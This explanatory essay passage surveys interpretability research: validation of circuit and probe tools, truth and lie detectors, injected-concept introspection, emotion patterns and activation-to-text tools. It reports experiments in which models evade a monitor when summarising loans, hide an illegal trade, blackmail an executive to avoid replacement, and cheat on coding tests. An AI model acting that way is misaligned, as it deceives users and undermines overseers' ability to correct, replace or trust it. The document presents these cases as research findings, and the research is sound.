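Whether these networks count as understood depends on the standard. The algorithm in Nanda's network, which has about 227,000 weights, is clear in outline, but the proven guarantees are for much smaller networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, sets a stricter standard. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, as a challenge to the field. ARC asks researchers to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights, without sampling its answers. For ARC to consider a network fully understood, the explanation and anything it leaves unexplained must together require no more information than training used to select the network.

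ARC's researchers worked out how a network with 10 weights picks the smaller of two numbers. They calculated that it should make a mistake about once in 13,000 tries, which is very close to the rate they measured. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands finds the second-largest of three numbers and has 32 weights, about a billionth as many as the language model Qwen3-32B.

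The next network ARC's researchers studied closely has 432 weights and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out what five of its 16 neurons do; one, for instance, tracks the largest number seen before the latest one. Using the same idea, they built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. Brown had complained that neuroscientists' findings would not let anyone build a computer. ARC's researchers can build a machine for this task, but they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own design, so they still don't know how the trained network finds the answer.

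In large models, researchers have explained individual mechanisms. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. The model uses one compact base-10 mechanism both for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. As long as that mechanism controls the output, researchers have good reason to expect correct answers to sums they have never tried. Nobody has explained the rest of the model to any of these standards.

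## Tests of interpretability tools where the right answer is known

For large models, researchers rely on tools that search for features and circuits automatically. Jonas and Kording advised trying such methods first on a system that people already understand. Neural networks are well suited to this because researchers can build one to carry out a procedure they have chosen. They can also replace all of a network's weights with random numbers and see whether a tool still reports features or circuits.

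### Networks built around a known program

In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) compared interpretability research to designing a microscope lens without ever having had a familiar object to view through it. Their software, Tracr, turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs reports, at each position in a string, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the resulting network, one layer marks each letter with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it isn't, and an attention layer then averages the marks up to each position. The network holds 14 numbers for each position, of which 12 describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. Researchers can therefore use this network to test a tool for locating intermediate results, because they know exactly what the tool should find.

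These networks are much tidier than trained ones, with mostly zero weights and a separate place for every variable. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by squeezing the variables into less space. They could shrink the 14 numbers to six with almost no loss of accuracy. But when they compressed a network that sorts numbers, its inner layers stopped matching the program, even though it still sorted almost perfectly. The program had recorded each number's place in the order by switching on one of several units, while the compressed network seemed to record it as the size of a single value. This left them without an exact answer to test tools against. They advised treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement, not a full validation. The method is still in use, and Sun and Toneva compiled their sorting and counting programs with it.

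In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to follow a known circuit. They took a compiled network and matched each of its parts to a part of a new network. During training, they replaced a part's value on one input with its value on another, made the same change in both networks, and penalised the new network when the outputs differed.

This kind of training can leave the network with computations that are not in the program. Suppose the program computes $3x + 2$ and the assigned part does so correctly, but one unassigned part adds $x$ and another subtracts it. The output is still right, and swapping the assigned part's value has exactly the predicted effect. Gupta and colleagues prevented this by also swapping values in the unassigned parts and penalising any change in the output.

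Gupta and colleagues' collection has 86 networks, and they used 16 of them to compare five methods for finding circuits. Conmy's method, which removes one connection at a time, clearly beat a method that learns which whole components to keep. A difference that large would occur by chance about four times in 10,000. Conmy's own comparison of the two methods had given a much less clear result. A faster method, which estimates the importance of each connection from gradients, did poorly, though a refined version of it rivalled Conmy's. These comparisons would have been hard to settle without known circuits. But the networks are very small and each performs only one task, so Gupta and colleagues judged that the networks had too few features for a useful test of sparse autoencoders.

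### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

In an ordinary language model nobody has a list of the right parts, so researchers usually choose between circuits by a faithfulness score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this score picks the better of two circuits. They ran each circuit with the signals from outside it replaced, and compared its output with that of the full model:

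$$F = -\,\text{average over prompts of } \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_S(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability the full model gives to answer $y$, and $p_S(y)$ is the probability the circuit gives it. A perfect match scores 0 and anything else scores below 0. The replacement signals can be zeros, averages over many prompts, or activations from another prompt, which researchers call resampling.

To check the score, Geng and colleagues measured each circuit's behavior on 100 new prompts. For most tasks, this second measure, $Q$, is the percentage of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model. They compared only circuits of equal size, since larger circuits tend to do better. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the lower $Q$ had the higher $F$.

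They began without any search method. For 14 tasks, four in pretrained language models and ten from InterpBench, they took an existing circuit and swapped some of its parts for parts outside it. With resampling, the score misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits on each of the four language-model tasks. On one of these, completing a year so that it falls later than a starting year, using zeros instead of resampling raised the share of misranked pairs from 4.4% to 53.4%. In those pairs, the higher-scoring circuit did worse on $Q$ by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

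Geng and colleagues then ran four search methods 30 times on each task, which gave 1,680 circuits. With resampling, the results on the four language-model tasks were:

| Search method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in $Q$ when misranked (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning which connections to keep (Edge-SP) | 13.2% | 1.96 |
| Estimating importance from gradients (EAP) | 15.9% | 1.82 |
| Removing one connection at a time (ACDC) | 20.6% | 0.87 |
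| Refined gradient estimate (EAP-IG) | 24.4% | 1.10 |

The mistakes are common, but most have little effect. A loss of one or two points means the chosen circuit gives a different answer on one or two more prompts in a hundred.

Some of the disagreement between $F$ and $Q$ may not be a mistake. Suppose the full model gives "Juana" a probability of 55% and "Kristi" 45%. A circuit that gives them 95% and 5% ranks the same name first as the model does, but scores −0.69. A circuit that gives them 48% and 52% ranks the wrong name first, but scores −0.01. The second circuit is worse by $Q$, yet its probabilities are much closer to the model's. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that small changes near a tie can flip an answer, but point to the many cases with large losses. They also tried two other scores, based on the margin between right and wrong answers, and found similar rates of misranking.

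Geng and colleagues' explanation is that the replacements disturb the circuit. Its parts still receive inputs from outside, so when those inputs change, the parts compute something different than they do in the intact model. To test this, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs with an average gap in $Q$ of 3.36 points. They restored the original signals on some of the outside connections, trying up to 50 random selections for each pair. For 96 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections, typically 17 connections, was enough. The results show that a ranking can depend on a few signals that belong to neither circuit. They do not show how often a typical restoration would help, because the researchers were searching for reversals.

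Geng and colleagues measured $Q$ under resampling too, which weakens the argument. The "better" circuit is the one that gave more matching answers while it received signals from other prompts, and if those signals distort $F$, they can also distort $Q$. In the comparison of search methods, $F$ and $Q$ were computed with the same kind of replacement, so they disagreed because they were computed on different prompts and measured different things. Neither measure shows which circuit is closer to what the intact model does. A neutral measure is hard to find, since running a circuit with nothing replaced means running the whole model.

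Some evidence suggests that $Q$ tracks the right circuit. The known circuits from InterpBench scored between 97% and 100% on it, and scores generally fell as more of their parts were exchanged. However, the published circuit for one of the language-model tasks, completing the documentation of a Python function, scored only 34%, and three of the four search methods did better on average. Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit can match a model's answers without being its mechanism, and claim only that the score fails to rank circuits by behaviour. That is still a problem for anyone who presents the highest-scoring circuit as the explanation, because a different replacement might have given another circuit the highest score.

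### A dead salmon and random networks

A tool can find a planted circuit and still be untrustworthy if it also finds circuits where there are none. In a famous neuroscience example from 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis tested each small volume of the scan separately, without correcting for the number of tests, and found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to follow the task. If each test has a one in 20 chance of finding an effect in pure noise, a thousand tests will produce about 50 false positives.

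*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) collects similar results from neural networks. In one demonstration, the researchers gave the language model BERT random weights and trained probes on its activations to tell whether a film review was positive. The probes did better than guessing, although this BERT had learned nothing. According to the paper, a correction for multiple tests removes this result, just as it would have fixed the salmon study. Cases are harder when a probe does much better than guessing but no better than it would on a random network. Random weights can be enough because the words of a review, such as "awful" or "wonderful", already hold the information, and random layers carry it forward.

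The paper therefore compares each probe with probes trained on 100 copies of the network that have random weights. If the probe does at least as well on $n$ of the random copies as on the trained network, then

$$p = \frac{1 + n}{101}$$

A small $p$ means that random weights rarely do as well. For film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but they did not significantly beat the random copies on any layer. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat the random copies only in the middle layers. Another test used Pythia-160m and probes for the latitude and longitude of places. The word vectors accounted for about 45% of the variation in location before any layer had processed them. The final layers of the trained model did significantly better than random layers fed with the same vectors, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what was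 in those vectors. A successful probe is therefore poor evidence that a model worked out whether a review is positive, although the trained BERT may still do so.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from passages that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other passages activated it too. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained ones. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance.

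Most features in the random copies responded to a single word or piece of a word. Such features are usually easy to describe, so an autoencoder can get a high average score without finding any learned concept. One exception was a feature active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it, badly, as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained models and the random copies when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models but not in the random copies, and some features in the trained models covered many words and still had accurate descriptions.

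Other results are more favorable to the descriptions. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that the scores did separate trained one-layer networks from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap between trained and random networks in their smallest models. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess network than from a random one.

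In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations by adding together about 20 patterns at a time from a list of 3,200, then trained four kinds of autoencoder on the sums to see whether they would recover the patterns. When some patterns were much more common than others, as in real text, all four kinds reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the patterns, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. When every pattern was equally common, the fourth kind recovered 99.9% of them, while one of the others recovered three out of 3,200. An autoencoder can therefore approximate a model's activations well using mostly the wrong patterns.

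As a control, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B but forced the patterns to stay close to their random starting points. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on how well descriptions fitted their features, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They did equally well on a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing what language people speak there. But each pattern could still turn by up to 37° from its starting direction, which leaves plenty of room for learning, so these results count less against ordinary autoencoders than they seem to. When the patterns could not move at all, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6.

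Heap and colleagues defend the autoencoders they tested on the grounds that a random network still performs a simple computation, passing on the structure of its input, and an autoencoder may capture that structure correctly. Korznikov and colleagues similarly describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. Both groups are right to distinguish autoencoders from the scores used to evaluate them. A feature for "Stark" is a real property of a random network, but it is a mistake to present it as something the network learned.

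*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies to two other defences. The first is that these faults belong to particular methods and better methods will fix them. The paper answers that most of the fixes so far, such as simpler probes and random baselines, are statistical controls that researchers reinvent case by case. The second is that a tool only needs to be useful in practice, which researchers can measure by comparing tools on practical tasks. The paper accepts usefulness as a goal but notes that such a comparison can also produce a false positive if it has no control.

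### The same request in other words

A reading of a model's features should not depend much on how someone phrases a sentence. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which a safety auditor decides whether to allow a request by looking at the model's most active features. For a request about growing a pathogen, the features concern pathogens and the auditor refuses. After a slight rewording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the auditor allows the request.

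They measured the effect by listing the 20 most active features before and after a rewording. If the lists are $A$ and $B$, their overlap is

$$J = \frac{\text{number of features in both } A \text{ and } B}{\text{number of features in } A \text{ or } B \text{ or both}}$$

Two lists of 20 that share 10 features contain 30 different features between them, so they score 10/30, or 0.33. Identical lists score 1. These are the averages over all layers for sparse autoencoders on five models:

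| Model | One word replaced by a synonym | All main words replaced | Sentence rephrased by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

A score of 0.78 corresponds to between 17 and 18 shared features, and 0.13 to fewer than five. In the worst layer of GPT-2, only about two of the 20 remained after a full rephrasing. Ladner and Althoff also tested transcoders, which are trained to imitate the output of one model layer instead of rewriting its activations. On GPT-2 the transcoders were much steadier than the autoencoders, scoring 0.79 for a single synonym, but on Gemma 2 they were less steady, scoring 0.57. These figures cover only the rewordings the researchers tried, so others might change the features more.

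It is less clear that the autoencoders are at fault. Ladner and Althoff point out that only a robust model should keep the same features, and in their GPT-2 experiments the model's prediction of the next word changed for 21% of the single-synonym rewordings. In those cases, a change in the features may accurately reflect a change in the model's computation. A dictionary synonym can also alter the meaning, as when "a bright student" becomes "a shiny student". The prediction stayed the same for the other 79%, so a large change in the features is harder to attribute to the model, though it could have reached the same word through a different computation.

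Ladner and Althoff tried to separate the two causes by retraining an autoencoder on one layer of GPT-2. They used a program to prove an upper limit on the difference between the autoencoder's output and the model's activations for every point in a region around the original sentence. Retraining lowered this limit by about 90%, but they could still guarantee a place in the list for only two or three of the top 20 features. They concluded that much of the remaining instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself. If so, a better autoencoder would show the auditor more accurately how GPT-2's internal state changes with the wording.

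### What a tool should pass first

Suppose a company wants to use a probe to tell whether its assistant registered that a bank transfer failed. It could first test the probe on small networks that it has trained either to use the bank's reply or to ignore it. If the probe cannot tell these networks apart, the company has no reason to trust it on the assistant. Passing would meet only the minimum bar that Lindner and colleagues described, because a large model does many other things at once.

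The company should then train the same probe on copies of the assistant with random weights. The probe will probably succeed on many of them, because it can rely on the word "declined" in the bank's reply. Only the improvement over those copies is evidence of something the assistant learned. Only 20 random copies are needed to bring $p$ below 0.05 if the probe does worse on all of them. The company should also reword the bank's reply, for example to "we could not complete this payment", and record whether the probe's reading and the assistant's own report both change. If the reading changes but the report stays the same, that would need an explanation.

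The company would still have to alter the activations, as Ravfogel and colleagues did with BERT, to check whether the assistant uses the information. Given Geng's results, it should repeat that test with more than one kind of replacement. If two explanations still fit, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting both instead of picking one. This recommendation does not cover exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses, but it would apply to a company that plans to act on the probe's reading.

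## Reading belief, deception and emotion from a language model's internals

Even a probe that passed these tests would not show whether the assistant believed that the transfer had failed, or whether it lied about it. Researchers have tried to find the missing evidence for belief, deception and emotion, and have made the most progress where they could change a model's internal state and predict what the model would do next.

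### Truth, common opinion and belief

One well-known method for finding a model's beliefs uses no labelled examples. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues gave models each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and trained a probe to assign each version a probability of being true. If $p^+$ is the probability for "yes" and $p^-$ the probability for "no", training minimises the average over many questions of

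$$\left(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. Burns and colleagues hoped that a probe could satisfy both conditions only by tracking truth, but Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that a probe can make both terms exactly 0 by tracking any other property that a question either has or lacks. For example, a probe can give 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" when the question has an even number of words, and the reverse when the number is odd. When Farquhar and colleagues added "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of prompts, the method tended to find a probe for the added word instead of the right answer.

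Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had criticised truth probes earlier the same year. They tested Burns's method and an ordinary probe trained on labelled statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". The ordinary probe did little better than guessing on negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Probes of Burns's type could score well on the formula without reliably separating true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann objected that a probe can do well by detecting something that usually accompanies truth. They thought that keeping track of the truth might help a model predict text, and they did not conclude that models have no beliefs.

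Common opinion is an obvious candidate, since a model trained on text has read a great deal of it. Suppose that truth and common opinion agree on 900 of 1,000 statements. A probe that tracks only common opinion scores 90% on truth. So does a probe that tracks truth but makes a mistake on one statement in ten:

| Probe | Right on the 900 where they agree | Right on the 100 where they differ | Overall |
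|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks truth, with some errors | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| Tracks common opinion perfectly | 900 | 0 | 90% |

Only the other 100 statements, on which truth and opinion differ, can distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks opinion. A random sample of 50 statements would include about five of them. Adding another 9,000 statements on which truth and opinion agree would make the test look more thorough but would not help distinguish the probes.

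Even those 100 statements would not show whether the probe had found what the model believes. If the model is mistaken about 60 of the 1,000 statements, a perfect probe for its beliefs scores only 94% on truth, and a probe that scores 100% is detecting something other than its beliefs. To tell belief from truth, researchers need statements that the model gets wrong. They usually find these by asking it, so they must trust its answers in some settings before they can use a probe to check its answers in others.

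Personas provide a harder test, because a model can write as a character whose opinions differ from both the facts and its usual answers. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters such as conspiracy theorists, and had people review them. They then tested whether eight probes from earlier work would flag the characters' false claims. Many failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona, so that a probe couldn't succeed by noticing that the prompt sets up a strange character. Von Klinski's group concluded that probes need training data in which truth is not correlated with other concepts, which means including many more statements like the 100 in the example.

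### What a belief would have to do

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann later proposed four standards for calling a pattern of activation a belief. The first is accuracy, at least on matters where the model should know the answer. The second is coherence. For example, if the pattern assigns a probability of 0.9 to a transfer having failed, it should assign 0.1 to the transfer having succeeded. The third is uniformity, meaning the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects. The fourth is use, meaning the pattern guides what the model does.

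No single standard is enough to identify a belief, since Levinstein and Herrmann expect many patterns inside a model to be roughly coherent, and the probe for common opinion in the example is fairly accurate. They treat uniformity as a matter of degree and expect real models to fall in the middle. If researchers found a highly uniform pattern on questions they could check, they could use it on questions they could not, such as whether a model is hiding something.

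The standards assume that a belief can be located in the activations. Many philosophers reject this. On their view, someone believes it is raining if they take an umbrella, say "it's raining" when asked, and so on, whether or not anything inside them corresponds to the sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that uniformity in particular goes beyond some popular definitions of belief. A model could therefore have beliefs on those definitions without meeting any of the four standards. Meeting all four would still not be enough for anyone who thinks belief requires consciousness.

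In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers set the more ambitious goal of identifying a model's propositional attitudes, such as believing that a transfer failed or wanting the user to be pleased. Each combines an attitude (believing, wanting, doubting) with a proposition, which is the content of a whole sentence. Most interpretability tools detect concepts, which are only parts of propositions. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge may be active when a model believes that the bridge is red, doubts that it is, or wants to talk about bridges, so finding the feature does not show which of these states the model is in.

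Chalmers proposed a "thought logging" system, which would take a description of a model's algorithm, perhaps with facts about its surroundings, and list all the model's propositional attitudes over time. The surroundings may matter because a model connected to a real bank and one connected to a perfect imitation could have the same activations but arguably be thinking about different things. More elaborate versions would also record the model's reasons for each attitude or the mechanism behind it. Chalmers pointed out that people can identify one another's attitudes only piecemeal, mostly from behaviour and occasionally from known links between brain states and attitudes. AI researchers have an advantage because they have the model's algorithm.

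Researchers who know a model's algorithm still need a rule for inferring its attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. Philosophers have proposed several. One takes a state to be about whatever normally causes it, and another assigns the system whatever beliefs and desires make its behaviour as a whole most reasonable. These rules can give different results. Suppose failed transfers reliably trigger a pattern inside an assistant, but the pattern never affects its reports. Under the first rule, the pattern might count as a belief that a transfer failed, while under the second it probably would not. Researchers therefore have to choose a rule before they can record any of a model's thoughts in a log.

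### Deciding which answers are lies

A model that says something different from what it believes is not necessarily being deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. To test a detector for it, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the paper argues that nobody has enough of them.

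Smith and colleagues adapt a classification of deception in animals. A stick insect deceives birds with the shape of its body and cannot stop doing so. An opossum plays dead when threatened, but does so by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden may simply have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and would act differently if the opponent's beliefs were different. Smith and colleagues want detectors for behaviour like the poker player's, because a system that plans around people's beliefs may also plan around their tests. A detector trained on behaviour like the opossum's might miss this kind of deception.

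It is often hard to tell whether a language model is deceiving strategically or acting on a reflex. In one case Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy that made the decision. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal what it was doing or acquired a reflex to write harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues think the reflex more likely in such a narrow task, but say that finding out would take further investigation, so nobody can yet say whether a good deception detector should flag this behaviour.

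Researchers can test whether apparent deception is planned or a learned habit by changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes as a plan would. If a dog keeps whining after its owner has plainly stopped believing it, learned habit is the better explanation. A company could tell its assistant in some runs that the user has the bank statement open, and in others that the user will never see one. If the assistant falsely reports success only when the user can't check, it's probably responding to what the user will believe. Even then, it could have learned to react to the words "bank statement", so the company would need to vary the wording too.

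Two more problems affect the labels. Chatbots usually try to be honest, so researchers often get deceptive answers by putting the model in a fictional scenario. It is unclear whether a model playing a liar is trying to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. If a prompt includes an invented news report that Australia has moved its capital to Sydney, a model that names Sydney as the capital contradicts its answers elsewhere, but it may be giving its honest view of the evidence.

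*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on a collection called Liars' Bench, where a reply is labelled a lie if the researchers told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise answers correctly. This labelling rule is sensible, and it depends entirely on instructions and behaviour. Because every lie in the training data comes with an instruction to deceive, a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The study therefore also tests each probe on other types of lie.

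Probes have scored well on tests of this kind. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using simple examples of honest and dishonest answers. They then tested them on more realistic cases, such as one in which the model plays a stock trader who acts on an illegal tip and hides it from a manager. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive ones. This is good evidence that the probe generalises from simple scenarios to more complicated ones. But the stock trader is a fictional character, so Smith and colleagues' question about role-play remains, and ordinary chat differs from the trading scenario in many ways besides honesty.

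In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) sought more reliable labels by training 13 models to have hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. The models reason in writing before they answer, and Cooney checked for the beliefs in that reasoning and on tasks outside the training. In a test of 31 open-weight models prompted to lie, four detectors had worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the two activation probes and a detector based on the probabilities of the model's words did much worse. Only a language model that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed). Part of its advantage came from the experiment's design, because Cooney had used the same reasoning to confirm the beliefs.

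Even a score of 0.82 would be hard to act on. Suppose the detector catches 82% of lies and passes 82% of honest answers, and one answer in 100 is a lie. Among 10,000 answers, it would catch 82 of the 100 lies and wrongly flag 1,782 honest answers, so only about one in 23 flagged answers would be a lie. Cooney concluded that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

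Smith and colleagues consider several ways to address the problem of labels and doubt that any is enough on its own. Looking for statements the model believes to be false avoids the question of intent but still requires knowing what the model believes. They think written reasoning is a sound source of labels for the models of 2025 but may not remain one. Training a model to deceive gives researchers more control over its behaviour, though they must still work out its motives. They suggest that, in the worst case, there may be no fact of the matter about what a current model intends.

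### Injected concepts and self-reports

A model's reports about its own states are easier to check when researchers create those states themselves. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in a 2025 study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a pattern for a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average for many other words. Lindsey then asked the model, without mentioning bread, whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about, and added the pattern to its activations while it answered.

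Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models, detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported an injected thought. To test whether the injection just made the model more inclined to say "yes", Lindsey also injected concepts while asking questions whose answer was plainly "no", and the model did not start agreeing. The model also could not have worked out the concept by rereading its own answer, because in the successful trials it reported something unusual before it had written anything about the concept.

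In another experiment, on intentions, Lindsey gave the model a sentence about a crooked painting, asked for a word that came to mind, and filled in "bread" as the model's answer. When asked about the word, the model usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey injected the "bread" pattern into the activations from before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting an unrelated concept did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to say something, and researchers can make it judge wrongly by changing them.

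These interventions show that an internal state can cause a report about that state without passing through the visible text. Lindsey described this result as "introspective awareness", using the psychological term in a limited, functional sense that makes no claim about consciousness. Models missed most injections even under good conditions, and they often added details about how the thought felt that no one could check. An injected pattern is also an artificial disturbance, so a model that can detect one may be unable to report the states that arise when it works normally. Ely Hahami and colleagues repeated the main experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a far smaller model, and again found a success rate of about 20%, but the model's performance collapsed when they asked it to pick the concept from a list. It was much better at judging how strong the injection was. Detecting a disturbance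 and sometimes guessing its content is a narrower ability than most people would mean by introspection.

Self-reports of this kind would be most useful in the bank transfer case. If the company injected "the transfer failed" into the assistant's activations and the assistant then reported a failure it had not read about, the company would know that the state can control the report. But it still would not know whether the assistant was in that state when it gave the false report.

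### Emotion concepts

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories whose characters felt one of 171 emotions, such as "calm" or "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. As a control, they removed patterns that varied in emotionally neutral text.

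The resulting patterns responded to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reported having taken some of the painkiller Tylenol and asked for advice. When the researchers raised the dose to dangerous levels and changed nothing else, the "afraid" pattern became stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker, though the prompt contained no emotional words. This suggests that the activations carry information about how frightening a situation is, but it doesn't show that this information influences the model's choices.

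The steering experiments tested that influence. In one scenario, the model works as an email assistant and learns that a company executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised the rate to 72%, and strengthening "calm" lowered it to zero. Strengthening "angry" moderately also increased blackmail, but at higher strengths the model tended to expose the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. One would expect roughly the same of an angry person, and the result is harder to explain if the pattern only made the model behave worse in general.

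In coding tasks whose tests the model could not pass honestly, strengthening an internal pattern associated with desperation made it cheat more often. Sometimes its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. In those cases, a reader of the text alone would have had no reason to suspect that the pattern was involved, so this is one of the better examples of a psychological description adding something to behavioural evidence.

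Anthropic called these states "functional emotions", meaning behaviour like that of a person with the emotion, driven by the model's representation of that emotion. It did not claim that the model feels anything. The internal patterns mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the text at that point, which is evidence against treating them as the model's moods. When the model wrote a story, they followed the character's emotions. In a conversation, there were separate patterns for the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker, whoever they were. A strong "desperate" pattern therefore means that the concept of desperation is shaping the next few words. To learn whose desperation it is, if anyone's, researchers must also look at what the model is writing.

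As with Leibniz's mill, inferring feeling from these measurements requires a theory that they don't provide. People who think an emotion is a state that plays a certain part in guiding behaviour will see the blackmail results as evidence that the model briefly had emotions. Those who think emotions require a body or conscious experience can accept the same measurements and conclude that Claude has learned how desperate people act.

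### Translating activations into text

Probes and steering patterns test for one thing at a time, so researchers must already suspect what they are looking for. Other tools produce words or sentences directly from activations, so they come closer to Chalmers's thought log. *LatentQA*, for example, trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. The training requires many activations paired with questions whose answers researchers know, for instance because the prompt contained them.

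Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement. Their tool uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a list of activations in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activations from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards both for a close match. Anthropic explains that researchers use the quality of the reconstruction to judge a description because they do not know what thoughts an activation encodes and so cannot check the description directly.

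If $h$ is a list of activations, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average over many texts, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions left out 20% to 40% of the variation. Before the main training, the researchers had trained both copies on ordinary summaries of the text the model had read so far, and this alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Much of what a description conveys may therefore be a summary of the passage rather than the model's interpretation of it.

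The most direct test of the descriptions was to edit one and see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line, before it had written any of the next, mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. When they added enough of it, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, but changing the plan in the description did change the model's behaviour roughly as expected from the description.

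Researchers have also used the descriptions to find causes they could confirm without the tool. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

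The descriptions also contain made-up claims. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims usually have the right theme but the wrong details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. These rules are useful for claims about the passage, which anyone can check against the text, but claims about what the model believed can't be checked this way.

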